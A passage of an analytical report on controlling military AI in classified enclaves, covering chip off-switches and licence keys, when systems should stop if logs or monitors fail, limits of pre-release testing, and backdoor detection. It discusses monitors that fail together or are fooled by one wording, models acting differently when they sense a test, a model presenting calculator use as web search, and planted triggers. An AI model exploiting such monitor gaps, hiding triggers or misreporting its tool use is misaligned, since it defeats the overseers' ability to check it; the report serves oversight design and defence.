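| Chips that accept only signed firmware | On sale, including Nvidia's H100 |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for small security devices, not for AI accelerators |
| Measuring power use to check a chip's work | Prototype |
| Slowing a chip by restricting its memory | Simulation |
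| Firmware licences, embedded off-switches and complete flexHEGs | Designs |
| Several parties jointly authorising AI chips | Concept |

Ma and Forzani, who ran the simulation, wanted a less drastic measure than a full shutdown, which also stops harmless work on the same chip. They modelled an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and restricted its *L2 cache*, a store of data that all its processing units share. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of long prompts by up to 80%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of answers by a similar amount. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

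A slower model would give people more time to investigate. But Ma and Forzani leave open how the chip would detect a dangerous model, and they have not built the hardware.

Legislation is also unfinished. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US proposal covering models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down such a model, with fines of up to $20 million per day. A law like this could settle who gives the order, but at an air-gapped site the order would still have to reach someone who could carry it out.

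Another bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with tracking chips' location rather than shutting them down. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is right, the industry's public doubts about chip security deserve some scepticism, but tracking a chip is much easier than building a reliable off-switch into it.

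### Stolen keys, sabotage and old chips

Someone who steals the signing key can issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch won't work against anyone who has them. Replacing the key is hard because the matching public key is wired into the chips. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, storing the keys in secure hardware, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. These measures limit the damage, but they can't restore the off-switch for a batch whose keys have leaked.

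A thief could not use the key to turn chips off, however, because the blocks accept permission to run but have no command to stop. This design therefore avoids the worst danger of a remote kill switch, which is that one stolen key could shut down every enclave at once. An enemy could still try to destroy all copies of the key, though keeping backups in several places helps guard against this. An enemy could also try to cut off the supply of licences, and longer licences or couriers would help there. A seven-day licence would give the military a week to restore contact, which might be enough in an exercise but not in a siege.

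In August 2025, Nvidia rejected built-in kill switches entirely, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and create single points of failure. Its example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but the Clipper Chip is a fair warning about security designs that outsiders cannot examine. The comparison is less convincing for an open design that the owner has agreed to install. Thousands of independent blocks also avoid a single point of failure inside the chip, though they all depend on the same key holder and may share a design flaw.

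Replacing old chips will take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add new hardware to the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for developing the most advanced models. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between late 2030 and late 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that much of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system in the meantime.

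This is a serious problem for a global treaty, but a smaller one for an enclave. A military that wants off-switches for its own models doesn't have to wait for the rest of the world to replace its chips. It could buy some of the first new chips produced, and use firmware licences in the meantime if manufacturers will supply them.

Anyone with a decrypted copy of the weights could still avoid the switch by loading them onto a server with older chips that lack it. To prevent this, the developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, which is one of the uses Aarne and Petrie propose for flexHEGs.

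### Who could hold the keys

Even if the switch is in hardware, someone still has to decide whether to renew a licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, so it treats custody of the key as a basic question of trust rather than a technical detail.

| Who signs the licences | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The unit using the model | No outsider can stop it during a battle | The unit can ignore an order to stop, and an enemy may capture the key with the chips |
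| A separate government office | It can check the unit, and its staff can get clearances | It may not object to misuse that the government itself wants |
| The developer | It knows the model's faults | A company gains a veto over military operations |
| The chip maker or cloud host | It already supplies the equipment | It gains the same veto, with less knowledge of the model |
| A foreign government | It may reassure allies or treaty partners | It can put pressure on the user in a crisis |
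| Several parties together | One stolen key is not enough | Disagreement or lost contact can stop the model |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have already suggested, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that companies could hold the keys, with chips requiring periodic authorisation from the company that provides the computing power. Petrie would prefer a regulator to hold them, because a chip maker might approve doubtful requests to avoid bad publicity. On a classified network, a company's key would give a supplier the kind of veto that the Department of War rejected in its dispute with Anthropic.

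A foreign key holder would be even harder to accept. NATO and the British Ministry of Defence have bought an American company's air-gapped cloud, and if its chips needed licences from Washington, the United States could disable them by not issuing new ones. Ansari considers such leverage the main objection to remote disablement. An allied government could address this objection by insisting on its own key for the chips it buys. It would then have to trust that the manufacturer had not wired in a second key, or inspect a sample of the chips.

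Sharing the keys makes any one party less powerful. Suppose there are *n* key holders and a licence needs signatures from *k* of them. A thief needs *k* keys to forge a licence, while *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block one by refusing to sign. With five holders:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Holders who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | All 5 together |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 |
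| 5 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 |

Requiring everyone's signature gives the best protection against theft, but it is also the most fragile arrangement. If each holder has a 99% chance of being reachable on the weekly renewal day, the chance of reaching all five is:

0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%

The renewal would fail in about one week in 20. If it needed three signatures out of five, it would fail about once in 2,000 years, assuming the holders' problems were independent. They would not be independent in a war, because one attack on communications could cut off all five holders. The holders would therefore need to be in different places and have different ways of reaching the enclave.

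Aarne and Petrie propose separate thresholds for changing the rules and for keeping the system running. Every party would have to approve a change, but a majority could extend the existing rules if the parties disagreed. This prevents one party from threatening to shut everything down unless it gets its way. With only three parties, though, any two could still make that threat against the third.

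An enclave could use a similar arrangement with three keys, held by the military command, an independent government inspector and the developer. Any two keyholders could renew the licence, so the developer alone could not stop the model and the command alone could not keep it running. If the inspector was unsure, the developer's knowledge of the model could be decisive.

The developer's key would make no difference whenever the command and the inspector agreed, so the arrangement would help only if the inspector was truly independent. The military might also reject the arrangement, because the inspector and the developer together could let the licence lapse during an operation. No one has tested such joint control on AI chips. Ansari calls it speculative, with open questions such as what should happen when a party does not answer.

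## Should a military system stop or keep running when a safeguard fails?

A licence that lapses during an operation is one example of a wider problem. Logs, classifiers and reference monitors also fail at times, usually while the model itself still works. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the model should keep running without them.

Security engineers tend to favor stopping the system. If a model runs while its log is down, nobody can find out later what it did, so an intruder has good reason to break the log first. Stopping a headquarters' model for a morning delays some reports, but that is a modest harm compared with letting the model run unrecorded.

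Stopping can do much more harm in combat. Suppose a model reads radio intercepts for a convoy and warns it of ambushes, and the logging program crashes as the convoy enters a valley. If the model must stop whenever logging fails, the soldiers lose their warnings for the sake of a record that an inspector might read weeks later. An enemy who learned of this rule could also target the logging program, since crashing it may be easier than defeating the model.

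### What the security catalogue asks for

NIST's catalogue of controls covers this in AU-5, "Response to Audit Logging Process Failures". The organisation must alert named people within a time it sets, then take any further action it has chosen. NIST gives three examples: overwriting the oldest records, recording nothing new, and shutting the system down. For the convoy, the first would lose last month's evidence, the second today's evidence, and the third the warnings. The organisation may also decide to do nothing beyond the alert.

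A stricter option, AU-5(4) "Shutdown on Failure", calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions, unless another way of logging exists. NIST still accepts that a logging failure may not be serious enough to justify stopping a system that supports the organisation's core mission.

The option is also voluntary in NIST's scheme. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, a page on a site that reproduces NIST's catalogue, shows that the option is in none of the *baselines*, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The high baseline adds a warning when log storage is filling up and real-time alerts for chosen failures, but no shutdown. The Committee on National Security Systems selects its own controls for classified networks, so it could still require the option there.

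The catalogue also contains a way to avoid the choice. AU-5(5) provides for a backup log, which may record only part of what the main one does. Suppose an enclave handles 5,000 prompts a day and each record, with its retrieved documents, takes 150 kilobytes:

5,000 × 150 kB = 750 MB per day

100 GB ÷ 750 MB per day ≈ 133 days

A spare 100 GB disk on a separate machine could therefore hold four months of conversations. It would be hard to justify either cutting the convoy off from the system or running without a record when a disk that size could prevent both. If the log is slow but still working, AU-5(3) allows the system to delay or reject traffic that exceeds its logging capacity, so prompts could wait in a queue until the log catches up.

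SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures", is broader. It requires the organisation to list the failures it expects and a procedure for each. NIST counts the loss of communications between a system and its operational facilities as a failure, which would cover a field appliance that loses contact with headquarters. The procedure may be to restart, shut down processes, call somebody or do nothing. SI-17 therefore leaves the choice to the commander but requires it to be in writing before the failure happens.

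### What the weapons directive asks for

The U.S. Department of Defense sets separate rules for weapons in its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023, and three of its provisions deal with stopping.

The most specific requirement concerns an attack already under way. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For example, a drone authorized to attack radars in one valley for 30 minutes must stop or request input when that time runs out. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't receive input, so it must stop.

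The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. It repeats one of the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

These provisions require an off switch and a person who knows how to use it, but they do not require a weapon to stop by itself when its log, classifier or monitor fails. A drone whose log had failed could keep attacking within its time and area limits and still comply with the rule on engagements.

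The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, to unarmed platforms or to cyber capabilities. A model that summarises reports is therefore outside it, although the 2020 principles are worded to cover the department's AI in general. It is less clear whether the directive covers a model that ranks targets for an officer. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. On that view, a failed safeguard on a classified server could count as a failed safeguard on a weapon.

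In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's most recent update. On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July on one proposal in Congress, though the panel's approval alone did not make it law.

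NSPM-11 supports both stopping and continuing, because it requires both controllability and robustness. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance even "outside intended operating conditions". A system that shuts down whenever a monitor crashes is easy to control but not very robust.

The memorandum is firmer about who may cause a stop. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, which rules out a remote switch controlled by a developer. The requirement is less clear about a developer's classifier that halts the model if the classifier crashes, since the company can't trigger the halt but did program it. The government could avoid this problem by deciding for itself, with the developer's advice, whether a crash halts the model.

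It is unclear how closely programmes follow such rules. A congressional watchdog reported in October that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). DefenseScoop reports that the department has shared little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. A written requirement for an off switch is therefore only moderate evidence that a given system has a working one.

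### How much an alarm is worth

Since the rules leave so much open, a commander needs some way to choose. Take an alarm that watches for breaches of a containment boundary. A breach occurs in 1 of every 100,000 hours. The alarm catches 99% of breaches, but it also sounds in 1 of every 10,000 hours when nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running:

real alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

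false alarms = 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10

chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

The alarm detects breaches very reliably, but breaches are so rare that ten out of eleven alarms are false.

Stopping is worth it if the expected harm from carrying on exceeds the cost of the outage:

0.09 × cost of a breach > cost of an outage

cost of a breach > about 11 × cost of an outage

If a real breach would force an outage anyway, stopping adds an outage only when the alarm is false. That lowers the threshold, so stopping is the better choice when a breach would do more than about ten times as much harm as an outage.

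For a team of analysts, a breach is clearly worse than an outage. Twenty people who lose the model for four hours lose at most 80 hours of work, while a breach could expose an informant. For the convoy, an outage may be worse because it could lead to deaths, while a breach might reveal only a route that will be out of date by evening.

The 9% figure can change, however. Suppose enemy attacks in wartime make breaches ten times as common while the false alarm rate stays the same. About half of all alarms are then real, and stopping is the better choice if a breach does just over twice as much harm as an outage. War therefore makes alarms more believable, but it also makes outages more harmful, and it is hard to say in general which effect is larger. Heavy traffic, dust and unreliable power could also cause more false alarms, as could an enemy who learned to trigger the alarm deliberately.

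A quick second check can help more than a better estimate of how the harm from a breach compares with the harm from an outage. Suppose an officer can run a test that confirms 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. A positive result raises the chance of a breach from 9% to 64%, and stopping is then justified if a breach would do more than 1.6 times as much harm as an outage. A negative result lowers the chance to about 1%, so a breach would have to do nearly 100 times as much harm to justify stopping. This works only if the test isn't prone to the same errors as the alarm and finishes before a breach could do its damage.

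The calculation also assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If half the secrets have leaked by the time anyone reacts, stopping can protect only the other half, and the ratio doubles to about 22.

Unlike an alarm, a logging failure does not report anything suspicious, but it may still be a sign of an intruder. If logging crashes by accident once in 1,000 hours and an intruder disables it once in 100,000, then about 1 crash in 101 is caused by an intruder. Stopping at every crash is worthwhile only if a breach would do more than about 100 times as much harm as an outage. With a more reliable logging program that crashed by accident only once in 100,000 hours, intruders would cause half of all crashes, and stopping would be much easier to defend.

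### Letting monitors vote

Another way to reduce false stops is to use several monitors and require some of them to agree. Suppose there are three, each of which causes a false stop in 1% of missions and misses 5% of real faults. If they make their mistakes independently and any one of them can stop the system:

false stops = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

missed faults = 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

If two must agree, a false stop needs at least two mistaken alarms, and a fault gets through if at least two monitors miss it:

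false stops = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

missed faults = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

| Rule | False stops, per mission | Missed faults, per real fault |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop the system | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree before stopping produces fewer false stops and fewer missed faults than a single monitor, so engineers often choose it for systems that must be both safe and available. Whether it is also better than stopping when any one of the three detects a fault depends on how common faults are. If 10 missions in 10,000 have a real fault, requiring two votes prevents about 294 false stops and misses an average of 0.07 more faults. The more cautious one-vote rule is then worth using only if a missed fault is at least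 about 4,100 times as harmful as a false stop. That could be true of a weapon that might fire on a friendly aircraft, but it is unlikely for a model that sorts reports.

These figures apply only if the monitors fail independently. Monitors, like containment layers configured from one template, often fail together. Three classifiers trained on the same public conversations may all miss the same disguised request, and three monitors on one power supply will all stop if it fails. An intruder who finds a wording that fools one monitor will try it on the others.

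Even a few failures with a shared cause can greatly increase missed faults and false stops. If each monitor still misses 5% of faults, but a tenth of those misses come from a cause that affects all three, that cause alone makes all three miss about 0.5% of faults. Under the "any one" rule, missed faults rise from 0.0125% to 0.51%, about 40 times as many. Under the two-vote rule, they rise from 0.7% to 1.1%. If a tenth of the false stops also share a cause, such as a power dip, the two-vote rule produces about four times as many false stops as before.

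It makes sense to combine monitors that work in different ways. One could read the model's answers, another could watch network traffic without reading any text, and a third could count tool calls and raise an alarm when there are far too many. They should run on separate machines, and preferably different teams should build them.

The designers must also decide how to count a monitor that has crashed. If it counts as a vote to stop, either of the other two can stop the system alone, and false stops rise to about 2% of missions. If it counts as a vote to continue, both of the others must vote to stop before the system does, and they will miss nearly 10% of faults. Voting reduces the effect of choosing between stopping and continuing but doesn't remove the choice, and operators can shorten the time it matters by replacing the crashed monitor quickly.

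### Always and never

Nuclear weapons engineers have worked on a similar conflict for decades. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise, even in an accident or in the hands of a thief or rogue officer. A simple lock helps prevent unauthorized use but makes it harder to guarantee that the weapon will work when ordered. When the United States introduced coded locks in the 1960s, some commanders disliked them because they feared the code would not arrive in time.

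Part of the solution is to use different components for the two requirements. A *strong link* is a switch that keeps electricity from the detonators until it receives a particular signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A *weak link* is a component the weapon needs in order to detonate, and it is designed to fail in a fire well before the strong link could. The weapon is then unusable but safe, and neither component interferes with a proper order under normal conditions.

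Some of this applies to AI. The lock is outside the thing it controls, as a reference monitor is outside a model. It also stays shut unless it receives a signal to open. But the comparison fails in several important ways.

A nuclear weapon sits idle almost all the time, so keeping it locked causes little disruption from day to day. A model on a classified network may answer thousands of prompts a day, and every hour it is locked disrupts its users' work. A slightly overcautious lock that would be tolerable on a warhead would therefore infuriate the model's users.

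"Never" is also much easier to define for a warhead than for an AI model, and engineers can't build a safeguard against an event they can't describe. Everyone agrees on what an unauthorised nuclear explosion is, and nobody could overlook one. People may disagree about whether a model's answer was dangerous, or fail to notice that it was wrong.

The weak link works because fire is physically different from normal use, but an intruder's prompt can look just like an officer's. The physics of a warhead also stays the same for decades, while the military may replace a model several times in a few years, and each replacement may fail in new ways.

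The comparison fits best at the point where an AI system's output becomes an irreversible act. Firing a missile and deleting a database are both rare, discrete events. A separate lock that requires fresh human authorisation can guard such acts, though it could not guard every sentence the model writes. If the lock fails, it should stay shut while the model continues to answer questions.

### Between running and stopping

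Most of the trouble so far comes from treating the system as either on or off. NIST already allows partial shutdowns and degraded modes when logging fails. Another control in its catalogue, CP-12, covers a *safe mode* with restricted functions. According to the security vendor UpGuard's *CP-12* page, an organisation has to document which conditions trigger safe mode, what it restricts, and how the system enters and leaves it. The exit procedure matters as much as the entry procedure, because staff may avoid safe mode altogether if they have no agreed way to restore normal service.

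| Response | What users keep | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff and record more | Everything | Any harm before somebody reacts |
| Remove tools that send, delete or give commands | Answers, searches and drafts | Wrong answers, and leaks through the people who read them |
| Read-only use | Searches and answers on screen | Wrong answers, and users reading what they should not |
| Fall back to an older model or ordinary search | A slower or weaker service | Faults that the fallback shares |
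| Full stop | Whatever they can do by hand | Harm already done, and harm from losing the service |

A partial response changes the calculation considerably. Return to the alarm that is right 9% of the time. Suppose that removing tools costs a tenth as much as a full outage and prevents 80% of a breach's harm. It is then worth removing them if:

0.09 × 0.8 × cost of a breach > 0.1 × cost of an outage

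cost of a breach > about 1.4 × cost of an outage

Compared with a partial shutdown, a full stop adds 90% of the harm of an outage and prevents only the remaining 20% of the harm from a breach, so it is better only if a breach is more than about 50 times as harmful as an outage. A partial shutdown is best when a breach is between 1.4 and 50 times as harmful, which probably covers a large share of military work. The exact figures are invented, but this range will be wide whenever a few tools account for most of the danger and little of the benefit.

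The right response also depends on what the model is used for. A system used for analysis can usually take the strictest response, because analysts can read the reports themselves and most of their work can wait an hour. If the log fails, the system could switch to a backup log and become read-only, then stop if neither log is working after a set time. If the check on which documents each user may read fails, the system should stop searching at once, because even in read-only mode it could show users documents they are not allowed to see.

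Planning is a harder case. A staff halfway through a plan may have no spare people to finish it by hand, as in the earlier example of a rescue under fire. When a monitor fails, the model could lose its power to send orders or change shared files but still help officers with the plan they have open. An officer would have to check and send each order. Freezing the plan at its last approved version carries its own risk, because the information in it becomes outdated. A list of targets from this morning may include a building that civilians have since moved into. Any plan or target list that stays in use after the model stops should therefore show when its information was last updated, and should expire.

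Weapons need different rules for different situations. For an attack that a commander chooses to launch, the default should be to hold fire, because delay usually does less harm than hitting the wrong people. This default also follows the spirit of the directive's rule on ending engagements. Cutting power to a missile already in flight, however, may only change where it lands, so its designers have to plan a safe state for it, such as turning towards empty ground.

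Defence against incoming missiles is the hardest case, because holding fire can kill the people the system protects. Under the directive, some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review that other autonomous weapons do. If a language model supports such a system and one of the model's monitors fails, the defence should drop the model and continue with its ordinary radar and fire-control software, under human supervision. This is fail-secure for the model and fail-operational for the defence, but it works only if the designers never made the defence depend on the model.

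In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official also said a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. This second claim goes further than the directive, which has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. The point about responsibility is still a fair argument for letting a commander overrule an automatic stop, since the commander will answer for the result.

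Some military equipment has a *battle short*, a switch that bypasses protective cut-outs so that a radar, for example, keeps running when it would otherwise shut down to prevent damage. An AI system could have a similar switch that takes two people to turn on, expires after an hour unless they renew it, and leaves a record on a machine that neither of them controls. Without the time limit, a unit tired of false alarms might leave it on permanently.

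The override should not cover a breach of the boundary between networks. A commander can reasonably accept the risk of a missing log or a crashed classifier, because most of that risk falls on the mission. But a breach can expose agents and units that the commander has never heard of, and one unit should not be able to accept that risk for all of them. The boundary should close when it fails, even in battle, so the unit should have enough of the model, documents and spare parts on its own side to keep working.

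## Can testing before delivery replace oversight afterwards?

A commander who has decided what should happen when a safeguard fails still needs to know how often the model will go wrong. On a classified network, most of that knowledge comes from tests the military runs before anyone uses the model. If those tests were good enough, losing live monitoring would hardly matter, and the developer would have little reason to ask to monitor the model in use.

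Testing is more useful in an enclave than on a commercial service. A company can replace the model behind its public service overnight, so a customer's tests from last week may no longer apply. In an enclave, the weights don't change after approval, and the military and its cloud hosts test every new version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government itself relied on Anthropic's description of this testing when it asked for judgment in its favour.

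### Fixed weights, changing conditions

The main weakness of testing before delivery is that an unchanged model may later be used in circumstances the tests didn't cover, such as a crisis in another region, a library of documents in another language, or a tool that the integrator connected last week. Because the model hasn't changed, nobody has an obvious reason to test it again. Much of the argument about testing confuses these new circumstances with changes in the model itself, such as the drift that worried Emil Michael.

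The judges who heard Anthropic's appeal in May 2026 did not clearly separate these cases. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Gregory Katsas told the company's lawyer to set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch and consider the model's unpredictability. He also thought it made little difference whether the court considered the current model or the one the military would need in three months, since AI by then would be "totally different from the AI of today".

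If a new model arrives in three months, that is a reason to test again. But a model can also surprise its users without any change to its weights, and repeating the same tests may not help with that. Bloomberg Government reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised a third concern, that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". These remarks from a hearing are evidence of how judges and lawyers understood the question, but they aren't evidence of how the model behaves.

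A simple calculation shows how failures can multiply while the weights stay the same. Suppose a model fails on 0.05% of requests to summarise a report and on 2% of requests to interpret intercepted messages full of slang. During testing, 98% of the requests are for summaries:

0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 0.09%

Then a crisis begins, and intercepts make up 40% of the work:

0.60 × 0.05% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.83%

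At 5,000 prompts a day, failures rise from about 4 to about 42 a day. A hash check would not detect this, because the files it checks would be unchanged.

New tools can have a similar effect. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied attacks in which tampered tools fed fragments of a malicious instruction to a group of AI agents. In 2,082 runs with five models and two sets of tools, the attack succeeded far more often with one set for some models and with the other set for others. Model size alone did not explain the difference. The models were much smaller than those the military is buying, but the result is good evidence that approval should cover a model together with its tools.

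### What a clean test record still allows

Suppose the military gives a model 3,000 test prompts that represent its real work, and it fails on none of them. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 0.1%

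At 5,000 prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means five failures daily. The model may well fail less often, but the tests cannot rule out this rate. The same arithmetic determines how many prompts an enclave must log before a rare failure is likely to appear.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures the limit allows at 5,000 prompts a day | Time to check the answers, at 5 minutes each |
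|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 a day | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 a day | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every two days | 2,500 hours |
| 5.5 million | 0.00005% | 1 a year | About 460,000 hours |

To rule out more than one failure a year, the testers would need to run about three years' worth of prompts and check every answer, which would take one person working 2,000 hours a year around 230 years. If the model failed once in the 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise to about 0.16%, or eight failures a day.

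The overall figure can also hide a higher failure rate on one kind of work. If only 60 of the 3,000 test prompts (2%) involve intercepts, passing all 60 leaves an upper limit of nearly 5% on the failure rate for that work. The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 originals, they might be worth little more than 100 tests, which would put the limit near 3%.

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating the chance that it will produce a dangerous answer. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance for each test prompt and found that the highest chances rise fairly regularly as the number of prompts grows.

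Take some invented figures. The riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase:

riskiest of 10,000 prompts: 4 × ⅔ ≈ 2.67, or about 1 in 460

riskiest of 100,000 prompts: 2.67 × ⅔ ≈ 1.78, or about 1 in 60

An enclave that handles 5,000 prompts a day would reach 100,000 prompts in 20 days. The testers would have warning of serious trouble even if they had never seen a dangerous answer.

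Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all their misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst prompt's risk about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a commander, though much better than no estimate. The method also assumes that the 90,000 later prompts are of the same kind as the 900, but a crisis would change the kind of prompts the model receives.

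### Making the tests resemble real work

OpenAI has tested a way to make the sample more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers compared their forecasts with how it behaved in use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

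The method is most useful for spotting large changes. When a problem's frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for the newest model, GPT-5.4, the method was not clearly better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

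The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model used its search tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause was that the simulated tools and software did not behave enough like the real ones, rather than any problem with the conversations. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Testing a model with imitation databases in an enclave should produce the same sort of error.

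Public conversations are a weaker substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with chats that volunteers had shared two to three years earlier. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of fault most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the rest. A developer without access to secret prompts could therefore use public chats to learn something about how its model will chat in an enclave, but much less about how it will behave as an agent there.

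The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Testing with real conversations reduces this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

### Looking for something planted

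The 0.1% limit offers no protection against someone who has planted a rare trigger, because a sabotaged model will pass all 3,000 tests if none of them contains the trigger. Whoever knows the trigger can also choose when to use it, so the failures may all come when they do the most harm. Ordinary tests are therefore weak grounds for dismissing the government's fear that a model could be altered before delivery.

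The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years on the problem in a programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Trigger inversion took more computing power than weight analysis but probably worked better, especially on larger models.

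Four detectors scored perfectly on the programme's original test set of language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators then tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In a round with simpler question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a perfect score on one set of hidden behaviours may not carry over to another.

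The programme did not cover models above 7 billion parameters, and a model with 400 billion is 57 times that size. Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that looked like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues add that poisoned training data is hard to exclude, since no single organisation can check all the public data that goes into a modern model.

Later work is more encouraging about simple triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of many sabotaged models to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the behaviour. The scanner collects these fragments, then checks which of them make the model ignore the rest of a prompt and give an unusually predictable reply. Testers need the model's weights, which the military has in an enclave, but they don't need to know the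 trigger or its effect.

The scanner found 36 of 41 sabotaged models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These figures are for hidden behaviours with a fixed output, such as one repeated sentence. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies each time, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft recommends the scanner only as part of a wider defence.

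Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a supplier's model contains a planted trigger. If the scanner catches 88% of planted triggers and never flags a clean model, a clear result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. If it catches only 20% of the triggers a skilled intelligence service would plant, a clear result lowers the chance to 1 in 125. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for the largest models.

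Some methods can point investigators towards a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that turned abusive when a prompt began with a special marker built around the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which compared several approaches on a common benchmark, found that some could flag a sabotaged model but none could reliably reveal the hidden behaviour. Searches often turned up jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get round a model's ordinary safety training.

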